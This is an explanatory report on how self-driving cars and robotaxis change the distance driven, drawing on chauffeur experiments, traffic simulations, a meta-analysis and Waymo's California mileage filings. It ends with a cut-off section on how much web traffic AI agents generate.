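Driving to collect someone or returning home after dropping them off accounted for 78% of the empty miles, errands for 13% and shopping for 4%. Some people who had commuted by public transport or bicycle took the car to downtown Sacramento and sent it home, because parking there was scarce and expensive. Millard-Ball had predicted this choice for San Francisco. Some errands were long, including a 120-mile round trip to deliver a package and a 45-mile one to collect food.

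The economic model from the previous section predicts part of this result. If a chauffeur removes the 45% of the cost of driving that is time, an elasticity of −0.4 implies 27% more driving. The measured increase was 33%, excluding empty trips. The close match is partly luck, because passengers still spend time in the car. The model can't predict the empty trips, because researchers estimated the elasticity from people who had to be in the car to use it. Sending the car out without passengers was a new kind of activity, and it nearly doubled the increase in driving.

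### Who changed most

| Group | Increase in VMT | Leaving out empty trips |
|---|---|---|
| All households | 60% | 33% |
| Elderly participants | 121% | 101% |
| People living alone | 113% | 58% |
| Families with children | 18% | −10% |
| Drove under 127 miles a week in 2018 | 137% | 110% |
| Drove 127–243 miles a week | 93% | 52% |
| Drove more than 243 miles a week | 27% | 5% |

The increase among elderly people came mostly from their own travel. Several had avoided driving at night or on highways, and with a chauffeur they went out more in the evening and visited places further away. Among families with children, driving with passengers fell by 10%, but the chauffeur drove so far without passengers that total driving still rose. Harb and colleagues suggest that these families had the least room in their schedules for extra travel.

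The percentages exaggerate some of the differences. A household that used to drive 100 miles a week and increased this by 137% added 137 miles. The households that drove most averaged 74 miles a day without a chauffeur, so their 27% increase put about the same amount of extra driving on the roads, roughly 140 miles a week.

VMT rose most, by 700%, in a household with an elderly member and another who couldn't drive because of a disability. The person with the disability had used public transport for every trip, and the chauffeur halved their one-hour commute.

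### Biases in the chauffeur experiments

The free driver probably matters less than it seems, because the Sacramento households still paid for fuel, parking and tolls, as they would with a self-driving car they had already bought. But the increase would be too high as a forecast for a robotaxi that charges by the mile.

Novelty inflates the result. One participant admitted to thinking of extra uses for the chauffeur just because the service would last a week, and about a third said they moved some activities into the chauffeur week. Harb and colleagues found no significant difference between the ordinary weeks around the experiment and the week from 2018, which suggests that people didn't move many trips, but a modest shift would be hard to detect with only 43 households.

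Of the nine households that had a chauffeur for two weeks, six drove less in the second week and two drove more. The novelty may have been wearing off, although a single outing to San Francisco could account for much of the difference. When Harb and colleagues excluded trips that began or ended outside the Sacramento region, the overall increase fell from 60% to 44%, so unusual long trips explain some of the increase but not most of it.

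The short duration also lowers the result. Two-thirds of participants said the experiment was too short for them to settle into a routine. Nobody would move further from work because they had a chauffeur for a week, but some people might if they owned a self-driving car, and they would then drive more.

A human chauffeur also limits how much people travel. The service was available for 60 of the week's 168 hours, and participants had to book it ahead, which ruled out some last-minute trips. About half said that the chauffeur's presence made them or their passengers uncomfortable. One cancelled a late-night outing because she wanted the driver early the next morning. 70% said they would have used a self-driving car more, though they were only guessing about their own behaviour.

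The choice of households probably pushes the result up. Harb and colleagues invited 862 households and recruited 50, seven of which dropped out when the pandemic began. Two-thirds of the participants said they couldn't wait for self-driving cars, and 88% had a university degree, compared with 29% of people in the region. Such people may well be the first to buy these cars, but they are not representative of everyone else. The researchers also recruited extra households that often walked, cycled or used public transport. These households increased their VMT by 102%, so including more of them raised the average.

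Requiring every household to own a car lowered the estimate, because it excluded many people who can't afford one or can't drive, and who might gain the most from a car that drives itself. People in the sample who couldn't drive raised the estimate slightly. Without the household whose VMT rose by 700%, the overall increase would have been 56%. Much of this travel was very valuable to the people who made it.

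The small samples make the results imprecise, though they don't bias them in either direction. Changes in the Sacramento households ranged from 3% to 700%, and some of the groups contained only about ten households. A much larger trial would have been expensive, since each household's chauffeur week cost about $2,500. The finding that people drive more is solid, because both experiments found an increase and the one in Sacramento is far larger than chance would explain. The 60% figure is much less certain. Harb and colleagues suspect it is too low, but the evidence for biases that inflate it is firmer. That evidence comes largely from recorded trips and the make-up of the sample, whereas the evidence that people would use a real self-driving car even more comes mostly from what they said. The simulations that Harb and colleagues cite, a method covered in the next section, give increases from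 1% to 79%.

Both experiments also took place on roads no busier than usual, because a few dozen households can't slow a city's traffic. If everyone had a self-driving car, congestion would discourage some of the extra trips, as it does on new highways. But congestion discourages people mainly by wasting their time. When an empty car spends another 20 minutes in traffic, its owner loses only a little electricity, so empty cars could keep making trips long after delays had led human drivers to stay at home.

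## Simulations of private and shared self-driving cars

Researchers use models to estimate what traffic would be like if a whole city had self-driving cars, based on assumptions about people, cars and streets. The main forecasts date from 2019 and 2020. Each covers only some of the reasons that driving might change, so it matters which numbers the researchers calculated and which they assumed.

### Household driving when time gets cheaper

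Taiebat and colleagues estimated how strongly households now respond to the cost of driving, then assumed how much automation would lower that cost. They used data from the 2017 National Household Travel Survey, in which US households log one day's travel. The 114,923 households in their sample averaged 16,254 miles and 482 hours of driving a year.

Taiebat and colleagues calculated the value of each driver's time from household income, because the survey doesn't include it. They valued time on work trips at the full hourly wage and time on other trips at half that. The average was $19.56 an hour. At the average household's speed, that is about 58 cents a mile, compared with about 10 cents for fuel.

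They then compared households with different driving costs per mile, adjusting for income group, family size, location and other differences. Households whose combined fuel and time cost per mile was 1% higher drove about 0.4% less. When they separated the two costs, a 1% higher fuel cost was associated with 0.1% less driving, and a 1% higher time cost with 0.4% less.

Most of the difference between how strongly people respond to time costs and to fuel costs follows from the size of those costs, though Taiebat and colleagues suggest that a behavioural quirk may explain it. In these data, time costs nearly six times as much per mile as fuel, so a household that cared only about the total cost would respond nearly six times as strongly to a change in the time cost as to the same percentage change in the fuel cost. The estimated response is only four times as strong.

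The forecast itself comes from a short formula:

new driving ÷ old driving = (1 + *X*)^0.1 × (1 − *Y*)^−0.4

Taiebat and colleagues assume that self-driving cars improve fuel economy by 5% to 20% and reduce the cost of travel time by zero to 60%. Earlier work comparing rail with car travel had suggested that time costs would fall by 25% to 60%, and a survey about a self-driving car with an office interior had suggested 26%. Under these assumptions, the average household drives 2% to 47% more.

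More driving doesn't necessarily mean more fuel, because the cars are also more efficient. A car that goes 20% further on a gallon uses a sixth less fuel per mile, so the expected saving is 16.7%. The formula then gives these results:

| Fall in time cost | Extra driving | Change in fuel use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | −15% | 9% |
| 25% | 14% | −5% | 71% |
| 60% | 47% | +22% | 235% |

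Cheaper fuel alone produces a rebound of only 9%. Nearly all the rest comes from the time automation saves, and people would respond to that even if the cars were no more efficient. Taiebat and colleagues calculate that a 38% fall in time cost would cancel the entire fuel saving. Applying the formula to their published elasticities gives a figure closer to 34%. Both figures are well within the range expected in earlier studies, so backfire is a real possibility in this model, though Taiebat and colleagues don't call it likely.

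Richer households respond more. The time elasticity is −0.47 for households earning over $125,000 and −0.29 for those earning under $25,000, so the largest forecast increases in driving are 58% and 35%. Because the richer group already drives more than twice as far, its average household would add about 12,800 miles a year, compared with 3,000 in the poorer group.

The estimated response of driving to travel time is the least reliable number in the forecast. Taiebat and colleagues calculated each household's time per mile by dividing its travel time by its miles, which exaggerates the response for two reasons. Households that drive long distances usually do so on fast roads, so their long trips may explain their low time per mile, rather than the reverse. And a household that overstates its mileage in the travel log will seem to have both more miles and less time per mile.

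The result also depends on the value assigned to travel time. When Taiebat and colleagues valued time on every trip at the full wage, the time elasticity shrank from −0.40 to −0.23. With that figure, the top of the forecast range would be about 26% instead of 47%.

Other omissions tend to lower the estimate of extra travel. The model covers only people who already drive, and its cars never travel empty. It leaves out travel by people who can't drive now, which another study cited by Taiebat and colleagues puts at no more than 14% of extra mileage. It also assumes that households don't move further from work. The model omits congestion and the price of the car too, but either could reduce the increase.

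### Cruising to avoid parking fees

Millard-Ball's 2019 simulation is mainly about empty cars. A car can avoid the parking fee by driving to a free street space elsewhere in the city, going home, or cruising, which means driving around until its owner needs it.

The cost of the first two options depends on distance. Millard-Ball estimated that San Francisco had about 35,000 free street spaces available, nearly twice the number of cars that pay to park downtown at the busiest time. Cruising is harder to price because its cost depends on time and speed. At 14 km/h, the average on major downtown streets in the afternoon peak, an electric car costs $1.98 an hour to run. At 2 km/h it costs only $0.48 an hour because the car covers far fewer kilometres, although each one costs more.

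A car that is cruising until its owner needs it therefore saves money by driving in congested traffic. Millard-Ball assumed that at every junction each cruising car would turn onto the slowest street, or the one with more cars if two were equally slow. It would avoid U-turns and streets so jammed that it might be late to collect its owner, and it would make one turn in a hundred at random.

He then added 7,500 of these cars to a computer model of the downtown streets, one every two seconds, and used a standard traffic simulator to calculate the queues and speeds. A few hundred cars were enough to cluster and slow down together. With 4,000 cars, less than 15% of the number that park downtown at the busiest time, their speed fell below 2 km/h. Cars that turned at random also slowed as their numbers grew, but they stayed about 5 km/h faster. When Millard-Ball let cars enter even the worst jams,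 speeds fell below 0.5 km/h.

The cars produce this congestion without communicating. Each one only compares the streets in front of it and takes the cheapest. When it joins a slow street, it slows traffic there further, which attracts the next car. A ban on communication between cars would therefore not prevent the jams. The jams covered only a small part of the downtown network, but buses and other drivers would be stuck in them too.

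Millard-Ball used the 2 km/h speed to price cruising, and gave each of 86,453 daily trips its cheapest option:

| Cheapest option | Share of trips | Cost per trip | Extra distance per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 40% | $0.64 | 2.7 km |
| Park as before | 39% | $0.00 | 0 km |
| Free street space | 13% | $1.34 | 10.3 km |
| Go home | 8% | $0.65 | 5.0 km |
| All trips | 100% | $0.48 | 2.8 km |

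Almost all the cars that park as before already park free, usually because an employer provides the space. The low speed is a plausible assumption if every car is self-driving. When cruising costs $0.48 an hour, the average cruising car is out for about 80 minutes, and the total for all cruising cars is 46,000 hours a day. Spread over twelve hours, that is about 3,800 cars at any moment, close to the number that brought speeds down to 2 km/h. The first few owners of self-driving cars would not face this congestion. When Millard-Ball priced cruising at today's speeds, only 6% of trips led to cruising.

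Across all trips, the average cost of parking falls from $4.66 to $0.48. Using an elasticity of −0.3, Millard-Ball calculated that this would increase car trips by 98%. The detours add 2.8 kilometres, or 8%, to an average round trip of 36.3 kilometres. He added the two percentages to get the 106% increase given earlier. Since the new trips would also include detours, compounding the percentages is more accurate and gives about 113%.

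Most of this increase depends on the elasticity staying constant through a 90% price cut. If demand followed a straight line instead, trips would rise by only 27%. The calculation also applies the increase to every trip, although 39% of drivers already park free and have no new reason to come. If only trips by drivers who now pay for parking increased by 98%, total trips would rise by about 59%.

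Millard-Ball varied the elasticity and the cost of cruising without changing the shape of the demand curve, and got increases in car travel from 62% to 152%. As a reason to expect a larger response, he cites San Francisco, where commuter driving rose almost in proportion when the city temporarily cut its parking tax from 25% to 10%. Results also depend heavily on the options in the model. In an earlier simulation of Seattle that he discusses, cars could drive to cheaper parking but couldn't cruise or go home, cheaper parking attracted no new trips, and driving rose by only 2.5%.

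Distance is also a poor measure of the harm from cruising, because a car moving at 2 km/h adds little to total distance but takes up road space the whole time. At today's traffic speeds, when few cars cruise, total driving rises by 112% instead of 106% because more cars travel to distant free parking spaces, but Millard-Ball expects much less congestion.

The traffic simulation contained only cruising cars. Ordinary traffic, delivery vehicles, buses, cyclists and pedestrians would make the streets slower still. The wider analysis also leaves out several things that could reduce the problem:

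- Garages might cut their prices to win customers back.
- Congestion might discourage some of the new trips.
- Self-driving cars might get through junctions faster than human drivers.
- The city might intervene, for example with the road charge that Millard-Ball proposes.

The analysis also doesn't settle whether anyone would sell a car that looks for traffic jams. Millard-Ball argues that owners and designers have every incentive to do this, since most of the harm falls on others. But a manufacturer would be easy to identify and regulate, and some owners would pay a little more to get their car back promptly.

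### Shared fleets and their empty miles

Shared fleets work like taxis, with each car carrying one customer after another. They need far fewer cars and parking spaces than private ownership. But a shared car has to drive empty from each drop-off to the next pick-up, so it can add miles even if nobody travels more.

Several early simulations of shared self-driving cars used Austin, Texas. Yan, Kockelman and Gurumurthy (2020), in *Shared Autonomous Vehicle Fleet Performance*, describe one from 2014 that modelled a ten-by-ten-mile area. Each shared car replaced about 11 ordinary ones, but total driving rose by up to 10%. In a 2019 simulation of the whole city, driving rose by 16.2% in a scenario where private self-driving cars were widespread and by 22.4% in one where shared ones were more common.

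Yan and colleagues simulated the region around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, where people make about 9.5 million trips on a weekday. They used samples of up to 5% of the region's trips, and a separate 20% sample of trips in the two central cities. They assumed that shared cars would carry every traveller in the sample, including people who now walk or take the bus, and that everyone would make the same trips as before. The simulator assigned a car to each request and calculated routes, waiting times and miles driven empty.

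In simulations, a shared car could serve about 30 trips a day, enough to replace about ten household cars, with an average wait of under five minutes. Total driving rose by 13%. The share of empty miles depended heavily on fleet size, as these results from the 5% sample show. Pooling means that strangers with similar routes share a car.

| Travellers per car | Empty miles without pooling | Average wait | Empty miles with pooling | Average wait |
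|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 2.5 minutes | 10% | 3.7 minutes |
| 7 | 18% | 4.9 minutes | 15% | 4.6 minutes |
| 10 | 25% | 13.7 minutes | 20% | 9.7 minutes |

With fewer cars, the nearest free one is usually further away, so it drives more empty miles and the customer waits longer. Higher density reduces empty driving. In the two central cities, with seven travellers per car and no pooling, 13% of miles were empty instead of 18%.

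Yan and colleagues report that pooling reduced the fleet's total mileage by 17% on average. Their detailed results suggest a smaller effect. In ten of the eleven comparisons between fleets with and without pooling, the change ranged from a slight increase to a 16% cut. The eleventh, an outlier, shows a 40% cut. The average cut across all eleven is about 10%, close to the cut of just over 8% in one of the Austin simulations.

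Yan and colleagues estimate that detours and stops for other passengers made the average pooled trip 34% longer from request to drop-off. With seven travellers per car, only a fifth of trips in the regional sample were shared, even though every simulated passenger was willing to share. A real fleet would have to persuade passengers to accept longer trips, probably with lower fares, which could attract more trips.

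In most of these scenarios, cars could wait at the kerb where they dropped off their last passenger. This would block busy streets, so Yan and colleagues also tested a rule that sent idle cars to nearby car parks. Total mileage rose by about 8%. Passengers travelled almost exactly as far as before, so the increase was all empty driving. Based on the paper's mileage figures, empty miles rose by about half across the region and roughly doubled in the central cities. A parking fee adds traffic in a similar way in Millard-Ball's model.

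The extra miles in these Minneapolis–Saint Paul results are not a rebound, because the number of trips is fixed. The same assumption makes the energy forecasts more favourable. Yan and colleagues estimate that a fleet of hybrid cars would reduce travellers' energy use by 21% and a battery-electric fleet by 64%, provided that nobody makes new or longer trips. Travel would have to increase by 27% to cancel out the hybrid saving and by 178% to cancel out the electric one. Backfire in energy use is therefore much less likely with electric cars, though the roads would still be busier.

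### What a 6% average means

In 2026 Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington published a meta-analysis of how self-driving cars affect vehicle miles travelled. Nordqvist (2026), in *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*, reports that it combined 195 estimates from 26 articles and found an average increase of 5.95%. According to Lopez (2026), in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*, the average was about 5.3% for shared cars and 6.9% for private ones. Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, counts 25 studies and objects that most are simulations.

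The individual forecasts vary widely around these averages. Taiebat and colleagues list earlier forecasts that range from a 30% fall in driving to a 160% rise. The 30% fall comes from a model of the Seattle area that varied the value of time, road capacity and parking costs, and that gave a 20% rise in some scenarios. An earlier review by researchers in Vienna, summarised by Mobility Lab, put the increase at 15% to 59% if many people own self-driving cars. Even the low end of that range is more than twice Naz and Mattingly's average for private cars.

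Part of the reason is that many models include only one or two causes of extra driving. Taiebat and colleagues count the longer and more frequent trips that people make when time in the car is less of a burden, but leave out driving by empty cars. Yan and colleagues include empty cars but no new trips. Millard-Ball notes that most forecasts of travel in self-driving cars ignore the fall in parking costs. If longer and more frequent trips add 14% to driving and empty cars add 13%, a city with both would have about 29% more driving, but studies that each cover one cause would report an average increase of 13.5%. The average of such models can therefore be well below the total effect, even if each model is accurate about the part it covers.

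The mix of studies also affects the average. The 195 estimates come from 26 articles, an average of seven or eight each, and many will be runs of one model under different assumptions. Yan and colleagues alone ran 22 scenarios with free use of the kerb. Unless a meta-analysis corrects for this, researchers who run more scenarios have more influence on the result. The overall figure of 5.95% implies that estimates for shared fleets received about three-fifths of the weight. That share does not indicate how many people will choose to share.

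The small difference between shared and private cars is particularly hard to interpret. The Austin simulation found the opposite, with more driving when cars were shared. The 60% increase in the Sacramento chauffeur experiment, though probably inflated, is nearly nine times the average forecast for private cars. Owners and taxi customers also face different prices, since a fare normally has to cover the vehicle and the company's other costs as well as electricity and wear.

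Even a 6% increase could matter on roads that are nearly full. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026) quotes Mattingly as saying increases of this size would be "completely sufficient to break the road" by jamming important junctions. But congestion doesn't have to rise with mileage if the cars also use the road more efficiently. SMU's *Autonomous vehicles could potentially cut DFW congestion* describes a model of the Dallas–Fort Worth region in 2045 in which widespread adoption reduces congestion and delays without new highway lanes. Duranton and Turner's findings suggest such a gain might not last, because drivers tend to fill whatever road space becomes available.

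Naz and Mattingly are more worried about empty miles than about the average. According to Streetsblog USA, they warn that empty miles could as much as double the distance a city's population drives in a day. A private car that drives home empty after every drop-off doubles its mileage. In the Minneapolis–Saint Paul simulation, 7% to 25% of a shared fleet's mileage was empty, depending on the fleet's size, its service area and whether passengers shared rides.

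## Mileage records from robotaxis in service

Robotaxis in California have been carrying paying passengers for several years, so researchers can compare the simulations with actual mileage. The California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page lists the data that companies carrying passengers in self-driving cars must file each quarter, including the distance driven, the number of passengers on each trip and the time cars wait between trips. Companies can redact figures they consider confidential. Waymo, which runs the state's only paid robotaxi service, redacts most of its data but leaves the monthly totals public.

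In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (2026), Abdelhalim analysed these totals from August 2023, when Waymo's full-time commercial service began, to December 2025. Waymo's cars made 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles, which the filings divide into three kinds:

- miles driven while a car repositions itself or waits for a request
- miles driven to collect a passenger who has booked
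- miles driven with a passenger on board

Only 53.6% of the miles were of the last kind. The other 46.4%, about 40 million miles, were empty.

The service became more efficient as it grew. Cars had a passenger for 36% of their miles in the first month, and that share levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025. Over the whole period, empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8. But total empty mileage kept rising because trips grew by an average of 15% a month, a rate that doubles them every five months.

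The table below uses monthly figures from Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the filings, and, for the latest quarter, from Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The last two columns are monthly averages.

| | December 2023 | December 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rides per month | 73,000 | 1.26 million | 1.41 million | 1.36 million |
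| Empty miles per month | 0.2 million | 3.7 million | 3.9 million | 5.3 million |
| Empty share of all miles | 52% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
| Empty miles per ride | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Passenger miles per ride | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Between December 2023 and December 2025, the share of miles driven empty fell by just over eight percentage points, while the number of empty miles rose 17-fold. The share fell because rides became longer; empty miles per ride were the same at the end of the period as at the start. Almost all the improvement in empty miles per ride came in the service's first four months, when it was very small.

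A larger fleet has cars closer to the next customer. Miles driven to collect passengers fell from 20% of the total to 12% over the same two years, but miles driven with no ride assigned stayed at just under a third. Abdelhalim told Streetsblog San Francisco's *Why, Robot* that having more cars on the road cancels some of the benefit. He added that robotaxis start from depots and have to spread out across the city, whereas human drivers start from homes already spread across it.

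### The rise in empty miles in 2026

From the second to the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's rides in California fell by 3% while its mileage rose by 18%. More than four-fifths of the extra miles were empty. In the first nine months of the year, its cars drove at least 39 million empty miles, almost as many as in the previous 29 months combined.

Hubbard suggests three reasons, though the filings can't confirm any of them. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, because weekly rides in July and August were about 9% below June's level. Waymo may have been preparing to serve new areas, since it reported on 18 counties instead of five. Or its cars may have been badly distributed while it gradually returned to the freeways after a pause of more than two months.

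All three could be temporary. The empty share has also changed before, falling from 45% in January 2026 to 41% in April. But a company that keeps expanding will often have new areas with few customers, so a problem that is temporary in each place could last for years across the fleet.

Empty miles take up road space and cost Waymo money. Its remote staff helped cars about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so interventions rose with mileage even though rides fell.

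### Other operators and private cars

Amazon's Zoox, which offers free rides in San Francisco, has followed a similar path on a much smaller scale. According to Platform Aeronaut's figures, the empty share of its mileage fell from 75% in January 2026 to 57% in June. Empty miles per trip fell from 4.9 to 3.2, much as Waymo's did in its first months, but trips more than doubled to about 13,400 a month, so total empty mileage rose by about 60%.

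Tesla publishes no comparable figures. It runs its California rides under the kind of permit limousine companies hold, which doesn't require quarterly filings, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

The filings cover only passenger services, so they exclude privately owned self-driving cars. The chauffeur experiments are still the closest evidence for cars that owners can send home or on errands.

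### A comparison with Uber and Lyft in New York

*How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* compares Waymo's record in California with that of Uber, Lyft and similar cars in New York. Open Plans, which campaigns to reduce driving in the city, produced it with the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and released it in July 2026.

Waymo's cars drove 0.71 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for the New York cars. Open Plans' *NEW STUDY*, a summary of the report, adds the passenger mile to each figure, for totals of 1.71 and 1.49. A robotaxi that replaced one of the New York cars would therefore drive 14.8% more miles to provide the same rides, including 45% more empty miles.

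Abdelhalim's totals give a ratio of 0.87, not 0.71, probably because he included the early months, when the service was less efficient. In Platform Aeronaut's figures, the ratio was 0.71 in March 2026, so the New York researchers may have used data from around then. The result depends heavily on the period chosen. At the third-quarter 2026 ratio of 0.92, a robotaxi would drive 29% more than the car it replaced.

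Streetsblog NYC, a news site that shares a parent company with Open Plans, describes the report's two scenarios. If 2,000 robotaxis began service without replacing any other taxi trips, they would add 293,800 miles a day to New York's streets. If they gradually replaced Uber and Lyft trips, they would add only the difference in empty driving. Assuming that the 293,800 miles include both passenger and empty driving, replacing the same number of passenger miles would add about 38,000 miles a day. The first scenario adds nearly eight times as many miles as the second, so the increase depends much more on what the rides replace than on how efficiently the cars move between them.

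The mileage gap between robotaxis and human drivers could widen if robotaxis park less while waiting for rides. In California, Waymo's cars spend an estimated 58% of their waiting time parked. The New York researchers calculate that each percentage-point drop in that share would raise empty mileage by 1.5%. If robotaxis in New York were parked for only 25% of their waiting time, a fleet of about 2,000 would drive roughly another 62,000 miles a day. The empty ratio would rise from 0.71 to about 1.06, and each robotaxi would drive 38% more than the car it replaced.

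Parking also affected mileage in a simulation by researchers at UC Irvine and UC Berkeley, which modelled 1,700 robotaxis making 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the cars drove much less when they were allowed to wait at the kerb. Streetsblog NYC (2026), probably citing the same study, says that a ban on waiting there raises daily mileage by nearly 60%. However, a waiting robotaxi takes up kerb space that a delivery van, a bicycle rack or a café might have used.

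The 14.8% figure compares robotaxis in California with human drivers in New York, so the difference may come partly from the cities. Passengers in New York are close together, so robotaxis might drive a smaller share of their miles empty there than in California if they could find somewhere to park. New York's human drivers also have a fairly low share of empty miles. Their ratio of 0.49 means that 33% of their miles are empty, while an estimate that Abdelhalim cites for conventional ride-hailing is over 40%. Erhardt and colleagues estimate only about 20% for San Francisco. Some of this variation may come from what researchers count, such as whether they include a driver's trip from home to the first passenger. By most of these estimates, robotaxis drive empty at least as much as human drivers do.

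### Waymo's reply

Waymo told Streetsblog NYC that its empty driving in California was "decreasing over time". The share of miles driven empty had been falling, but the total number of empty miles had not, and the share rose the next quarter.

Waymo also objected to the idea that it could take over New York's whole taxi fleet. It had just over 3,500 cars nationwide, while more than 100,000 people drive for hire in New York City. A fleet that small would probably have a modest total effect at first, but its size doesn't change the extra driving per ride. Waymo agreed that parking would be a problem in New York and said that letting its cars wait at the kerb would reduce empty miles.

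Waymo's best argument that it will limit empty driving is that it owns its cars, so it pays for every empty mile. Uber and Lyft left much of that cost to their drivers. A New York City report describes how ride-hailing companies oversupplied the market with cars to keep waiting times short and attract customers, which left drivers without passengers for over 40% of their working time. In 2018 the city stopped issuing new licences for a year.

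Waymo has a stronger reason than those companies to avoid waste, but it also wants short waiting times, and keeping empty cars near likely customers can shorten them. When Waymo decides how many cars to keep on the road, it has to weigh that advantage against the cost of electricity, wear and remote staff. It doesn't have to count the delay to everyone else, so it will probably run more cars than is best for the city.

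### Riggs's case against the forecasts

Riggs argues that records like Waymo's should replace the simulations behind Naz and Mattingly's average of about 6% more driving. Riggs reviewed the studies in their meta-analysis and found that they typically use models in which automation makes travel cheaper or less tiring. People in these models travel more when travel costs less, so the models can hardly produce anything but an increase in driving. In Taiebat and colleagues' formula, for example, any fall in the cost of time increases driving, and only the size of the increase varies.

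Riggs also objects that few of the studies use passengers' observed behaviour, the fares they pay or the number of people in each car. Many rely on travel surveys from before ride-hailing became common. The models tend to leave out how companies learn to run their fleets better. He points to Waymo's empty share, which fell from about 63% in 2023 to about 44%.

He is right that a model can't confirm its own assumptions, which is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts. But evidence from outside the models also supports the assumption that people travel more when it takes less time and effort. Duranton and Turner found this effect in traffic on new highways, and Harb and colleagues found it when they gave households a chauffeur.

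The mileage records give Riggs less support. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, no more than a quarter of a shared fleet's miles were empty, while Waymo's share in 2026 has been between 41% and 48%. At least some of the models' estimates of empty driving were therefore too low. Part of the reason is that Yan and colleagues assumed everyone in their sample would use the fleet, which puts the next passenger much closer. Waymo's share may fall toward their figures if it becomes a far larger part of city travel.

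Researchers also can't use Waymo's records to test the main prediction about private cars. Someone who switches from Uber to Waymo was already a passenger, so the switch saves them no driving time, and they still pay a fare. The forecasts of large increases mostly concern people who now drive themselves and would own a self-driving car. Riggs's proposal that operators publish a minimum set of data would improve the evidence about robotaxis, but not about these people.

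### What the rides replace

An average Waymo ride in December 2025 involved 6.7 miles of driving, 3.8 with a passenger and 2.9 without. How much of this was additional depends on what the passenger would have done otherwise:

| Without the robotaxi, the passenger would have | Miles added per ride |
|---|---|
| taken an Uber or Lyft with New York's empty ratio | about 1 |
| driven the same distance in their own car | 2.9 |
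| walked, cycled, taken a bus or stayed at home | 6.7 |

Waymo's cars drove 8.4 million miles in California that month. They would have added about 1.3 million miles to the roads if every ride had replaced an Uber or Lyft trip, and all 8.4 million if every ride had replaced a bus trip, a walk or no trip at all. The filings are consistent with any figure in that range.

In Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox*, a Waymo manager said the company wants to get people out of their own cars, but the company gave no evidence that this was happening. The article also quotes San Francisco's latest congestion report, which says it is reasonable to expect that robotaxis add to driving as earlier ride-hailing services did. Driving in the city has increased, but a citywide total can't show how much of the increase came from robotaxis.

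Surveys of passengers would help show which trips Waymo's rides replace. Erhardt and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that about half of ride-hailing trips with human drivers don't replace a car trip. If the same were true of Waymo's rides, and the other half replaced private car trips of the same length, the average ride would add 4.8 miles of driving, for a total of about 6 million miles in December 2025. This is only a rough estimate, because robotaxi fares are different and robotaxis may attract different passengers.

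Some of the additional trips will be very valuable, for instance to people who can't drive. But they use a lot of road for the number of people they carry. A Waymo car had an average of 0.7 people in it over all its miles that month, while an ordinary car always has at least its driver. The delay this causes depends on where and when the cars drive. Waymo redacts the number of trips in each neighbourhood, so outsiders can't tell how many of the empty miles are on crowded streets at rush hour.

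## Traffic logs: how much of the web's traffic comes from agents

California requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage, but nobody has to report what AI agents do on the web. Web servers do log the requests they receive, though, and firms that deliver or protect websites publish totals from millions of these logs. The totals give a fair idea of how much web traffic is automated, but it is much harder to tell how much comes from agents doing something for a user.

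### From a question to page requests

Someone comparing hotels runs a search, opens a few pages and reads them. An AI assistant does roughly the same. It queries a search index, opens some of the results, perhaps tries again if a page fails to load, and writes an answer from what it found. Each page it opens is a request to the site's server.

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured these requests in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*. They put test pages on their own servers, gave AI services a page's address and a question they could answer only from that page, and read the server logs.

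| Requests per question | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| After a temporary server error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Page missing or forbidden | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Endless redirect | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |

xAI's system sends several requests at once, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A server under strain can also ask visitors to wait before they try again. When Chen and colleagues asked for a ten-second pause, no service waited and then retried.

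Delegation can also reduce the number of requests, because all three companies keep copies of pages and use them to answer other people's questions. OpenAI's copies lasted about half an hour, and Anthropic's and xAI's could last a day or more. If a hundred people ask ChatGPT about the same page within half an hour, it may fetch the page only once, while a hundred people with browsers would each request it. Keeping copies doesn't reduce requests for pages that are rarely read.

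These tests didn't cover searching for pages or comparing them, because the researchers supplied the address. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) searched the logs of Glasp, their site of YouTube summaries, for signs that ChatGPT compares pages. They grouped ChatGPT's requests that arrived within three seconds of one another from the same network. About 24% of the groups included two or more pages, compared with 16% when they shuffled the request times at random. So ChatGPT sometimes opens several pages of one site together, but not often. Glasp's logs can't show which other sites it opened for the same question.

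Shopping agents seem to compare more products than people do. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) finds that 77% of agents' activity in 2025 was on product and search pages and 2.3% was on checkout pages, a ratio of about 33 to 1. People also look at many products for each one they buy, but the report gives no equivalent ratio for them.

None of these studies counted the pages people open for the same tasks. The earlier worked example assumed that an agent sends five requests for each one its user would have sent, but nobody has measured the real ratio.

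### 57.5% or about a third

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, announced that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic online "for the first time in the Internet's history". More than a fifth of the web uses Cloudflare's network. According to Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*, bots made 57.5% of requests in the company's data and people made 42.5%. Prince attributed the change to the growth of agents.

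flyingpenguin's blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* objected that about two-thirds of traffic is human when the same dashboard is set to "All". That figure is correct. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) found that bots made 35.2% of all requests in Cloudflare's data for the same month.

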